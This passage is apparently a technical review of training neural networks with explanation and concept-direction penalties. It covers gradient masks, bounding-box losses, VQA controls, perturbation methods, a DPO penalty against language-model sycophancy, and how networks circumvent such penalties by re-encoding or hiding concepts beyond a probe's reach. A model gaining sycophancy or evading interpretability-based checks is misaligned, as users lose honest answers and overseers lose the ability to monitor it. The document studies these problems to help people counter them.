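The researchers tested this on digits whose colour revealed the answer in training but misled the network in the test. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so they penalised the scores of single pixels but not those of groups. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. It stayed at 0.2% with the gradient penalty and reached 10%, which is chance, with a penalty on expected gradients, a score described below. The method clearly reduced the network's reliance on colour, but most of the problem remained.

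They also trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch beside them. Penalising the classifier for using the patches raised the F1 score, which combines missed cancers and false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.61 on test images without patches. Leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.59, so most of the gain did not require an explanation loss.

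An explanation loss can also raise an input's importance score. In a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues increased the importance of race and its interactions, so that the model could learn how other features differ between groups. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly rated as high-risk fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the model instead gave rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

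Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, constrain how scores relate to one another instead of fixing a target for each input. Their score, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the data:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i],

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. This avoids the choice of a single baseline, such as a black image, which would give black pixels no credit. In training they often used one random baseline and one α per example.

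They placed three penalties on these scores. The first penalizes differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, the second does the same for genes that interact, and the third concentrates the scores on a few inputs. That last penalty uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, because a penalty on the total size of the scores can be smaller for a model that uses more inputs. For example, a model that gives all 118 inputs a score of 1/236 has a total of 0.5, while a model that gives one input a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a total of 1.

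The Gini penalty was tested on health records by training models on only 100 examples to predict whether patients would be alive ten years later. Over 200 random samples, it gave more accurate and sparser models than penalties on weights or gradients. The smoothness penalty more than doubled accuracy on very noisy photographs but reduced accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%.

Etmann and colleagues also wanted sparse scores because they did not know which positions in their tumour spectra were misleading. They penalised the absolute and squared values of the LRP scores at every position, without a mask. They trained each network on spectra from one laboratory and tested it on other patients' spectra from a second laboratory. Balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%, was 37.3% with ordinary training and 77.4% with the penalty. A linear model restricted to a few selected peaks reached 75.5%,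 only slightly below the penalised network.

Shao and colleagues (2021) penalised influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would alter the trained model. They describe how snow in a training photograph shaped what the model learned, while input gradients describe how snow affects the current prediction.

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) uses a curve supplied by an expert instead of a mask. For example, an expert might expect body mass index to fall as a person runs more miles per week. The method computes the average effect of that input on the network's prediction and penalizes differences between the slope of this effect and the slope of the expert's curve. A flat curve means the input should have no average effect on the prediction, which is roughly equivalent to a mask. The expert can also specify whether the curve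 includes indirect effects, such as the effect of running on body mass index through diet. The method does not test whether the expert's curve is correct.

### Bounding boxes on everyday photographs

Most of these experiments used small or artificial data sets and different networks, so their results are hard to compare. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs that often contain several objects. It used bounding boxes, which take less work to draw than exact outlines.

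They compared four losses on the relevance map of an image:

- The L1 loss pushes scores towards 1 everywhere inside the box and 0 outside it.
- The per-pixel cross-entropy loss rewards high scores inside the box and puts no limit on scores outside.
- A generalised form of the loss by Ross and colleagues penalises squared scores outside the box.
- The Energy loss, which Rao and colleagues proposed, maximises the share of all positive relevance that lies inside the box.

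The Energy loss depends only on the share of the total positive score that falls inside the box. If the positive scores add up to 6 inside the box and 4 outside, the share is 60%, and halving every score leaves it unchanged. Halving would reduce the square of the total outside from 16 to 4, even though the relative scores had not changed. To avoid this effect, Erion and colleagues rescaled their image scores before penalising differences between neighbours, and Rao and colleagues divided theirs by the largest score before applying the squared penalty.

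The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between the share of relevance inside the box and classification performance. The L1 loss gave the best overlap between the relevance map and the box, as expected, because it trains the map to fill the box. These measures use the same maps that training optimised, so they show that the losses worked as designed, but not that the networks relied more on the objects.

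The results also depended on the network and the layer. Applying the loss at the final layer improved all the network types. At the pixel level, B-cos networks, whose design makes each input's contribution easy to compute, did much better than standard ones. The best B-cos network placed 71.7% of its positive relevance inside the boxes and had an F1 score of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for a standard network scored by gradient × input. Applying the loss at an intermediate layer of a B-cos network gave similar pixel maps and made training 1.7 times as fast, because the extra backward pass was shorter.

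Training needed few annotations. With boxes on 25 images, 1% of the PASCAL VOC training set, the share of relevance inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points and F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked almost as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected results with the Energy loss but made results with the L1 loss much worse, because the L1 loss then rewarded relevance on the extra background.

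Better localisation usually reduced F1. The background helps to identify objects in the test photographs too, so a network that ignores it loses useful information. A few configurations improved both measures, and one of them raised localisation by 7.2 points and F1 by 1.4.

Rao and colleagues tested the method on a version of the waterbird data in which the background is misleading, again with boxes on 1% of the training images. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. They then reversed the task, having the model classify the background and masking the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 62.8% with the Energy loss. Training did not optimise the measure that improved, but 56.1% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

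### Do the masks have to be right?

An extra loss can improve a model simply by making it fit the training data less closely. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this possibility in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about images. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most bananas in the training images are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to every question about the colour of a banana. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark reveals such guessing by changing how common each answer is between training and test.

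Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved results on this benchmark by making answers more sensitive to image regions that people considered relevant. HINT trains the model to rank regions in the same order as people do. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with random regions and with irrelevant ones, which they obtained by inverting the human scores. Without either method, the model's test accuracy was 40.1%.

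| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the rows were not statistically significant, and any two versions of a method were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions. All versions also fitted the training data less well. For HINT with human cues, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and test, HINT and SCR lowered held-out accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

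Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by reducing the model's bias towards common answers. To check this, they dropped the image cues and added a loss that trains every answer's score towards zero. For a correct answer, the sum of this loss and the original one is lowest at a score of 0.5 instead of 1, which keeps the model from becoming very confident. Applying the added loss to only 1% of the data gave 48.9% accuracy.

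Models trained with the human cues more often had their most influential region among the three most relevant ones. But even with the cues, this was true of only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, and it did not make the answers more accurate. The researchers recommend that future work repeat their controls and report training accuracy as well as test accuracy.

*Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) found a similar result with written explanations, which models received while learning to identify how two things in a text are related. Randomly corrupting the explanations hardly changed how much they helped.

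The criticism applies to some explanation losses more than others. On the toy images, the masks determined which of two rules the network learned, and a general regulariser could not do that reliably. Erion and colleagues ran a control much like the random cues. Their penalty on interacting genes improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, but when they randomly rewired the gene network, the result did not differ significantly from training without the penalty. Etmann and colleagues found that ordinary weight decay, one general regulariser, did not solve their problem, though the linear model's good result suggests that sparsity of any kind may have been enough.

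Ying, Hase and Bansal responded to the VQA result in *VisFIS* (2022). They combined an alignment loss with training on altered inputs that required the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, become unsure without them, and ignore changes elsewhere. This improved accuracy both on familiar data and under changed conditions. Human cues can therefore help in VQA, but this method used them for more than aligning sensitivity scores.

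### Changing the inputs instead

If a background should not affect the answer, a developer can also change it during training and require the model to give the same answer. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that this addresses a basic weakness of gradient penalties, which constrain the model only at the training examples.

If the model computes f(s) = 3s² − 2s³ and the snow signal s is always 0 or 1 in training, the gradient penalty is zero because the slope is zero at both values, but the output still rises from 0 to 1 as s does. Heo and colleagues prove that, for a class of smooth random functions, a gradient penalty limits the effect of the unwanted input everywhere only if the model is very smooth overall. Forcing that much smoothness can damage the parts of the model that should respond sharply.

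They tested three ways of changing the masked inputs. One adds random noise, another searches for the change that harms the prediction most, and the third computes a guaranteed bound on the harm from any change within a given range. The figures are accuracies on the worst group of examples:

| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
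| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst change found | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Guaranteed bound | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Worst change + gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Guaranteed bound + gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Searching for the worst change beat the gradient penalty on all three data sets. Combining the two was usually better still, but on the plant leaves the worst-change method did slightly better without the gradient penalty. The leaf test may favour training on changed inputs, because it replaces the background with a uniform colour. Heo and colleagues left influence functions out of the comparison because Shao and colleagues' code was not public.

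The poor result for contextual decomposition is compatible with the 97.2% that Rieger and colleagues reported on Decoy MNIST, because Heo and colleagues used a version in which the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps sides with the digit. They also used a different network from Rieger and colleagues for the skin lesions.

The combination worked so well on the decoy digits because each method made up for the other's weakness. The gradient penalty made the decoy's gradient tiny, but it also shrank the digit's gradient, so the decoy's was still typically 26% as large as the digit's. With the guaranteed bound, the ratio was 5%, but the decoy's gradient itself remained large.

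Adding random noise to irrelevant inputs fails to stop a network from using them when there are many, because the network can average the noise away. Suppose D irrelevant inputs all equal the label, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input, the best linear model gives them a combined weight of D/(D + K). For K = 10, this weight is 9% with one irrelevant input and 90% with 90 of them.

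Changing the inputs also has practical drawbacks. Searching for the worst change slows training, and the guaranteed bounds become too loose to be useful for large networks. Ross and colleagues preferred gradients partly because using them doesn't require a developer to decide what a realistic change looks like, which is harder for a medical record than for a patch of pixels.

On the skin lesions, higher worst-group accuracy also came with more missed cancers. No cancerous image has a patch, so a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer finds many cancers but raises many false alarms. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining it with the worst-change search gave 69.6% on those benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers. A missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm in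 cancer screening, so doctors might reasonably prefer the original network's errors, unless they can adjust the corrected network's threshold to recover the missed cancers.

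## Training a model on which internal concepts it may use

Drawing masks for a chest drain is laborious because the tube takes a different course on every X-ray. No mask can be drawn for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Fel and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to a direction in the network's activations.

### Penalising a direction

The first part of the network, the encoder, computes activations z at one layer, and the rest, the readout, turns z into a number s(z), such as the logit for "waterbird". A concept direction v of length 1 gives each example a coordinate a = z·v, which measures how strongly the concept is present. A score measures how much s depends on a, and the penalty is the average of its square.

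Fel and colleagues define seven versions of this score. Four appear below for the readout s = 2z₁ + 0.5z₂, where z₂ is the background coordinate. The photograph being scored has z₂ = 4, and another photograph has z₂ = −2.

| Score | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of s along v | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | Slope multiplied by the coordinate a | 0.5 · 4 = 2 |
| Deletion | s(z) minus s with a set to 0 | 2 |
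| Shuffle | s with another example's coordinate, minus s(z) | 0.5 · (−2 − 4) = −3 |

Each value is the background's weight, 0.5, multiplied by a number that does not depend on the readout. For any affine readout (a weighted sum plus a constant), the squared and averaged versions therefore differ only by a constant factor, as with the gradient penalties compared earlier. The factor multiplying the squared weight is 1 for the gradient, the average of a² for gradient × input and deletion, and twice the variance of a for shuffle. If the coordinate varies between examples, every penalty is zero exactly when the readout gives the concept no weight.

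With a nonlinear readout, the scores can disagree. For s = ReLU(a − 1) at a = 0, the gradient, gradient × input and deletion scores are all zero. Replacing a with 3, its value in another example, raises s from 0 to 2, so only shuffle detects the dependence. Shuffle also creates combinations missing from the training data. If every landbird stands on land, swapping the background coordinate between examples gives some landbirds the value for water. Deletion and shuffle need a second run of the readout but no double backpropagation.

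A developer can add random noise to the coordinate during training instead of using a penalty. For an affine readout and half the squared error, noise of variance σ² raises the average loss by σ²/2 times the squared weight on the concept, which is exactly a gradient penalty with λ = σ²/2. Noise on many redundant pixels failed in the previous section because the network could average it away, which it can't do if the concept occupies a single direction.

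Dreyer and colleagues had already penalised gradients along concept directions in 2024. Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training in 2022. This method copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and trains the network to match a chosen causal model's output for the combination. The shuffle penalty is similar, but it copies a single coordinate and trains the network to keep its output unchanged.

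### A good detector can be the wrong direction to penalise

Training a probe to detect the background and penalising the direction it uses can fail even if the probe is perfectly accurate.

Suppose one unit's activation is z₁ = T + n, where T is 1 for water and −1 for land, and n is the photograph's brightness. A second unit responds only to brightness, so z₂ = n. The best probe for T computes z₁ − z₂, which equals T. The readout z₁ + z₂ has zero slope along the probe's direction, because raising z₁ and lowering z₂ by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. But the readout equals T + 2n, so moving a bird from land to water still raises it by 2.

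The difference of means avoids this problem. Over photographs with the same range of brightness, the average activations for water and land differ by 2 in the first unit and 0 in the second. A penalty along this direction pushes the readout's weight on z₁ to zero, so the readout no longer depends on the background. The probe's direction is best for reading the concept because it cancels out brightness, but the difference of means is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. Fel and colleagues take this distinction from neuroimaging, where researchers call a direction like the probe's a filter and one like the difference of means a pattern.

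They compared the two directions on their bird photographs, using a frozen encoder, the gradient × input penalty and the same penalty strengths for both. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the direction of a logistic probe, although both directions came from the same balanced images.

They also tested directions that maximise R²·V^γ, where R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the coordinate along the direction, V is the coordinate's variance, and γ sets how much the variance counts. In the brightness example, if n has variance 1, the probe's direction has R² = 1 and V = 0.5, and the difference of means has R² = 0.5 and V = 2, so γ = 0 selects the probe's direction and γ = 1 selects the difference of means. On the birds, γ = 0 gave only 61% worst-group accuracy with a linear readout and 63%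 with a nonlinear one. Accuracy levelled off for γ between 1 and 2, then fell as the direction turned towards whatever varied most in the images. A range of directions therefore works, but choosing one by how accurately it detects the concept gives poor results.

The difference of means also needs suitable data. If every waterbird in the training set is over water, the difference between water and land photographs includes the difference between the kinds of bird, and penalising that difference would also discourage the network from using the birds. Fel and colleagues used 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so that the differences between birds cancelled out.

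Probes may also detect a concept easily in places where changing it has little effect. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that probes can detect sycophancy in several parts of a language model. But steering, which adds a direction to the activations, worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

### Birds without counterexamples

Many remedies for misleading backgrounds give more weight to the few training photographs in which bird and background do not match. Fel and colleagues' training set has no such photographs, so these remedies cannot work on it. The test set shows 256 other birds, each on both backgrounds, with 128 images for each of the four combinations of bird type and background.

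The researchers used DINOv2, a vision network that summarises an image in 384 numbers. When they trained all its parameters, penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three random seeds. Penalties at an earlier layer, the ninth block, gave between 85.9% (gradient × input) and 93.8% (shuffle). When they froze DINOv2 and trained only the readout, all seven penalties gave more than 94%.

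With a trainable encoder, they recomputed the direction every 100 steps, because the encoder can move the background information to another direction during training.

These results depend on the 128 paired images, which supply the combinations that the training set lacks. The pairs have no bird labels, so a developer cannot simply add them to the training data, but could train the network to give the same output for both images in a pair, much like the methods in the previous section that altered backgrounds. The researchers compared their penalties with three methods that erase the background from the activations. The erasure methods matched the penalties when the encoder was frozen and did worse at the ninth block. This comparison does not show whether penalising a direction is a better use of the pairs than training on them directly.

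### Rules that depend on other concepts

A penalty can also apply only when a chosen concept is active, as in the work of Fel and colleagues. They took both these concepts and the features the model should ignore from a sparse autoencoder with 300 concepts, trained on a frozen vision network, so nobody had to mark these features in the images.

For photographs of golf balls, they specified that the readout should rely on the tee if one is visible and on the ball otherwise. They tested this rule by covering parts of the image. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the class logit by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a readout trained to rely on the ball, covering the ball lowered the logit by about 50% and covering the tee had no effect. On images without a tee, the two readouts behaved alike.

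They also trained two readouts on the same photographs of chain saws. Covering the wood lowered the wood-based readout's logit by about 75%, and covering the saw barely changed it. Covering the saw lowered the saw-based readout's logit by about 63%, and covering the wood slightly raised it. These tests are more convincing than the researchers' heat maps because they measure how the output responds when the image changes, which the penalty did not do during training.

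### Chest drains and directions found by a language model

Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and would then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

Fel and colleagues trained a linear readout on a frozen X-ray encoder, using 576 images with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on equal numbers of all four combinations. A penalty along the drain's difference of means, computed from 600 annotated images, closed most of this gap.

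They then used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find the direction:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the X-ray activations and kept the 120 features that best separated images with and without pneumothorax.
2. For each feature, the language model saw the five training images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. It scored from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue.
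3. The researchers kept the features with scores of at least 8 and used them to rank the 600 images. Within each diagnosis, they compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%.
4. The difference of means between these groups gave the first direction. They could add up to seven more, which described how the difference varied from image to image.

One prompt told the language model that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and produced 24 features. Another described misleading cues only in general terms and produced 38, including electrode leads, printed text and image borders. With either set, several penalties matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

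This is a promising way to find shortcuts that nobody has named in advance, but the experiment still depended on drain labels. The researchers needed them to select the 600 images, which included equal numbers of patients with and without drains in each diagnosis. They also needed them to measure worst-group accuracy on validation images, which they used to choose the penalty strength and the number of directions.

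The small test set makes the comparison with balanced training uncertain. With 25 patients per group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the standard error of an accuracy near 56% is about 10 points. Running three seeds does not reduce this uncertainty, because every run used the same patients. The main comparison also favored the language model by using several of its directions but only one from the annotated pairs. Using eight directions improved the results for annotated pairs too, so at least part of the gain may come from the additional directions rather than the language model's choice of features.

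Even 56.0% is close to chance, so none of these classifiers would help a doctor diagnose pneumothorax. The experiment is evidence only about reducing reliance on drains.

### Sycophancy in preference training

Many language models go through preference training after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which they learn to imitate good replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

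Blank and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3, an open language model, became much more sycophantic during this stage. In their test, the model answers a factual multiple-choice question, and the user then claims the answer is wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers the model changes.

The cause is hard to find in the training data. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote most of the preferred replies, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one. DPO trains on the difference between the preferred and rejected replies, so it may pass on a trait of the larger model that isn't visible in any single reply.

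Fel and colleagues repeated the search for sycophantic examples and got similar results. A language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and more often in the rejected replies than in the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated their sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly.

They computed this direction from pairs of replies to a challenge, where one reply abandons the original answer and the other keeps it. Before using the direction in training, they checked that it affected the model's behaviour. Steering along it changed the sycophancy rate from 90% at one extreme to 0% at the other, whereas steering along a random direction lowered the rate only to 43%.

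The penalty then applies to the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one. DPO trains the model to increase this margin. The penalty discourages increases through the sycophancy direction but not through other features.

With the gradient × input penalty, OLMo 3 7B kept roughly the sycophancy rate it had before DPO and made the usual gains on six capability benchmarks. Removing data, changing the rewards of individual examples and adding special instructions to the training prompts also reduced sycophancy, but the model then learned less of what DPO teaches. Lowering the learning rate had much the same effect. Gradient × input also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B with penalty weights between 0.1 and 1. The result was least certain for the 32B model, because ordinary DPO had increased its sycophancy less.

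The shuffle and noise penalties failed, although they used the same direction as gradient × input and are equivalent to it for a fixed affine readout. Fel and colleagues suspect that these penalties need individual examples to show some sign of the behaviour. This could explain why shuffle failed, because swapping sycophancy coordinates changes very little if they are similar in almost every reply. It explains the noise penalty's failure less well, since the developer chooses the size of the noise. They also suggest that gradient × input may have changed the training gradient more strongly, but their experiments do not establish why it succeeded.

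Preventative steering, which adds the sycophancy direction to the activations during training, also did fairly well. Adding the same vector to every example has no lasting effect on an affine readout, because the readout's constant term can cancel it. The affine theory is therefore a poor guide to which method will work in a language model.

The researchers also located where in the network the penalty had its effect by copying five consecutive blocks from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. Groups of blocks ending at or just after the penalised layer carried over about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy and changed the average benchmark score by at most 0.6 points. Copying single blocks from after the penalised layer had no effect. Most of the change therefore happened in the encoder.

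After one training run on the 7B model, the original direction was worse at separating replies that give in from replies that hold firm. Its AUROC, the probability that a random reply of the first kind scores higher than a random reply of the second, fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly fitted linear probe still separated the two kinds perfectly.

This was an easy test for the new probe. The replies came from five short templates for giving in, such as an apology for a mistake, and five for holding firm, such as a statement that the original answer was correct. The probe was fitted on the same templates with different questions. Its perfect score shows that the model still distinguished these phrases, but subtler forms of agreement might be harder to detect.

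### What a developer has to supply

Penalising a concept requires examples that isolate it, and collecting them can be a large part of the work. The bird experiment used paired photographs, the first X-ray direction used 600 annotated images, and the sycophancy-probe run used 4,706 conversations, which the researchers sorted by whether the model gave in. A language model may be able to suggest candidate concepts that nobody has thought of, as it did for the X-rays, but someone still has to check them.

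The penalty also has to use the right direction, because a penalty along the wrong one can fall to zero while the unwanted behaviour remains, as in the brightness example. A similar problem arises when a concept spans several directions and the penalty covers only one.

In the bird experiment, the penalty does not conflict with the task loss, because the birds' shape predicts the label just as well as the background does. In other tasks, the model may need the unwanted concept. Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work, warns in an essay on its approach to training that many methods fail because they work against what the model would learn through gradient descent.

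Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results: it announced that it had raised $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, to design models with interpretability. The accuracy and sycophancy figures above are the company's own, so independent tests would be valuable, especially on larger models. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Fel tells Booth that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the directions easier to find, but Booth reports that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

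Outside researchers can repeat much of the sycophancy experiment because Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, has published the preferred and rejected replies, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes.

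## How a model can satisfy the score without changing what it uses

Hobson's failed experiment with digits is a simple example of circumvention. He trained a network so that relevance would fall on the part of the image that ought to matter, but the network satisfied this measure without learning what he intended. He linked the result to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. His post does not document how the network did it.

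### Relevance in the right place

A made-up network shows one way this could happen. Let b be a background pixel that is 1 over water and 0 over land, and let a₁ and a₂ be two pixels on the animal, both equal to 1 in every training image. The network computes

f = 3b + 10a₁ − 10a₂.

The last two terms cancel on every training image, so the output is 3b and depends only on the background. For an image with b = 1, gradient × input gives scores of 3, 10 and −10. Their absolute values add up to 23, and the animal's pixels account for 20 of that, or 87%. If training changes the 10 and −10 to 100 and −100, the animal's share rises to 99%, but the output on every training image stays the same, so the task loss does not penalize the change.

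Some other scores would show that the animal makes no net contribution to the output. Its signed scores add up to zero, and removing both of its pixels leaves the output at 3. But the Energy loss of Rao and colleagues maximises the animal's share of positive relevance, which is still 10/13, or 77%.

With a small change to the network, the signed score and the removal test fail too. Let f = 3b + 10a₁ − 10, where −10 is a bias. The animal now has a signed score of 10, and removing it lowers the output from 3 to −7. Yet a₁ is 1 in every training image, so the output on those images is still 3b. Replacing the animal's pixels with those from another training image doesn't change the output, but replacing the background's pixels does, so this replacement test gives the right answer for both networks.

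On some inputs, a score constrains some of a function's properties, such as its slopes or its outputs when parts are missing. Many functions share those properties but differ in other ways, and training can settle on any of them with a low total loss. Researchers have altered an image classifier's explanations while keeping its predictions the same.

Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation", another common term, because "obfuscation" suggests an intention to hide something, which gradient descent doesn't have.

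### The background moves, disappears or changes form

In the made-up network, anyone can still read the background from the pixel b. When a penalty applies to a concept direction inside a network with a trainable encoder, the encoding of the concept can also change. Fel and colleagues found three reasons why the background's original direction can stop detecting it in their bird classifier: the network can encode the background along a new direction, remove it from the layer, or keep it in a form that no linear probe can read.

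When the penalty was kept on its original direction throughout training, the encoder began to represent the background along directions that the penalty did not cover. The difference of means between water and land photographs barely changed direction during ordinary training, but with the penalty it turned away from where it had started. Worst-group accuracy still rose, so the penalty had some benefit. But once the readout ignores the penalised direction, the penalty is zero, and nothing in the loss prevents the encoder from supplying the same information along another direction.

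Recomputing the direction every 100 steps made this much harder. With the gradient × input penalty, the encoder then largely stopped representing the background at the last layer. The researchers tracked the average activation for each of the four combinations of bird and background. Under the gradient × input penalty, the averages for water and land backgrounds merged for each type of bird. Under the plain gradient penalty, the averages moved but stayed apart, so the background remained readable.

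The network has lost the information about the background by its last layer, rather than continuing to use it in a hidden form. Neither the original probe nor a newly fitted nonlinear one could recover the background there. Because the new probe was more powerful than the network's own readout, the readout is very unlikely to have been using the background.

Whether losing a concept is a problem depends on the concept. A bird classifier can do without the background, but a chatbot that has to refuse harmful requests must be able to recognise them. Once a layer loses a concept, nobody can monitor it at that layer either.

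Training sometimes removes only part of the information a probe can detect. When DINOv2 was trained with gradient × input, the AUROC of newly fitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84 (chance is 0.5), while that of the original direction fell to near chance. In ResNet-50, a new linear probe could still detect the background throughout training.

Only the erasure methods used for comparison changed how the model encoded the background. One of these, LEACE, makes the average activation the same for both backgrounds, so no linear probe can tell them apart. When the researchers applied it at the ninth block of DINOv2, the original direction's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could distinguish the backgrounds again.

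The information had remained in second-order statistics, which describe how coordinates vary together. For example, suppose two coordinates are each 1 or −1 and average zero for both backgrounds, but always have the same sign for photographs of water and opposite signs for photographs of land. The averages don't distinguish water from land, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for water and −1 for land. Later layers can compute something close to this product and turn the background back into a linear signal.

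The relevance penalties did not have this effect at the ninth block, where the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC of at least 0.98 after training.

### Why gradient × input can erase a concept

Gradient × input is the product of the readout's slope g along the concept direction and the coordinate a along that direction, so it is zero if either is zero. The encoder controls a directly, so training can lower the score by erasing the concept.

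A stop-gradient, which treats a as a constant when differentiating, blocks this route. Fel and colleagues tested intermediate settings by multiplying the gradient that flows through a by a number ρ, where ρ = 0 is a full stop-gradient and ρ = 1 is the usual penalty. For small values of ρ, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Above a critical value, the original probe abruptly stopped detecting the background. Stronger penalties lowered this critical value.

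The switch appears in a small example where a = 2, g = 3, and training lowers the penalty (a·g)² in very small steps without any task loss. These steps keep a² − ρg² constant at its initial value, 4 − 9ρ. If ρ is below 4/9, this value is positive, so a² stays positive and g goes to zero. The readout stops using the concept, but the encoder still represents it. With ρ = 0.2, for example, training ends at a = 1.48 and g = 0. If ρ is above 4/9, a goes to zero instead, and with ρ = 1, training ends at a = 0 and g = 2.24.

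This example does not explain why stronger penalties lower the critical value. Without a task loss, λ changes only the speed of training.

The integrated gradients and deletion scores also contain the coordinate a, so penalizing them can erase a concept in the same way. At the last layer of the fully trainable network, the gradient, SmoothGrad and noise penalties kept the original direction's AUROC near 1, while the penalties with the highest worst-group accuracy lowered it towards chance. A developer may therefore have to choose between the highest worst-group accuracy and keeping the concept readable.

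### Why a removed concept comes back

To find out why a concept moves, Fel and colleagues analysed a small linear model with a stricter intervention than a penalty. The encoder computes the activations z = Wx, a fixed projection P deletes the part of z along the concept's direction, and a linear readout computes the output ŷ = wᵀPz. The readout receives no information along the deleted direction, so the model can use the concept again only by encoding it in other directions.

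Let x_u be the unwanted input, and let W_u be the encoder's weights on it. Write δ = ŷ − y for the error on an example and E for the average over the data. With half the squared error as the loss and very small steps, gradient descent changes these weights at the rate

dW_u/dt = −(Pw)·E(δ·x_u).

The vector Pw is the part of the readout that remains after the projection. It has no component along the deleted direction, so the old encoding along that direction receives no gradient and does not change. The new encoding grows along Pw.

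E(δ·x_u) measures how strongly the model's errors depend on the concept. In a well-trained model it is zero before the projection, because the model already uses x_u as well as it can. Removing the concept leaves an error that x_u could correct. If x_u is independent of the other inputs and has variance 1, E(δ·x_u) is −β immediately after an exact removal, where β is the weight of x_u in the best linear predictor. The new encoding therefore starts to grow at the rate ‖Pw‖·β, where ‖Pw‖ is the length of Pw.

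Suppose the target is c + 0.5b, where the bird signal c and the background signal b are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden unit carries 0.5c, which the readout multiplies by 2. Another carries b, which the readout multiplies by 0.5. The projection deletes the second unit, so the output is c and the error is −0.5b.

A single gradient step of size 0.1 adds 0.1·2·0.5 = 0.1 to the weight from b to the first unit. That unit now carries 0.5c + 0.1b, and the output is c + 0.2b. This restores 40% of the background's original effect without changing the weight from b to the deleted unit. In general, the concept's weight in the output initially grows at a rate of ‖Pw‖²·β, because the readout multiplies the new encoding by Pw again.

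The concept returns quickly because the new encoding's growth doesn't depend on how much of it already exists. If the growth were proportional to the encoding, an encoding that started near zero would develop slowly. The linear model returns to its original reliance on the concept when trained to convergence, even though a score along the deleted direction would be zero throughout training.

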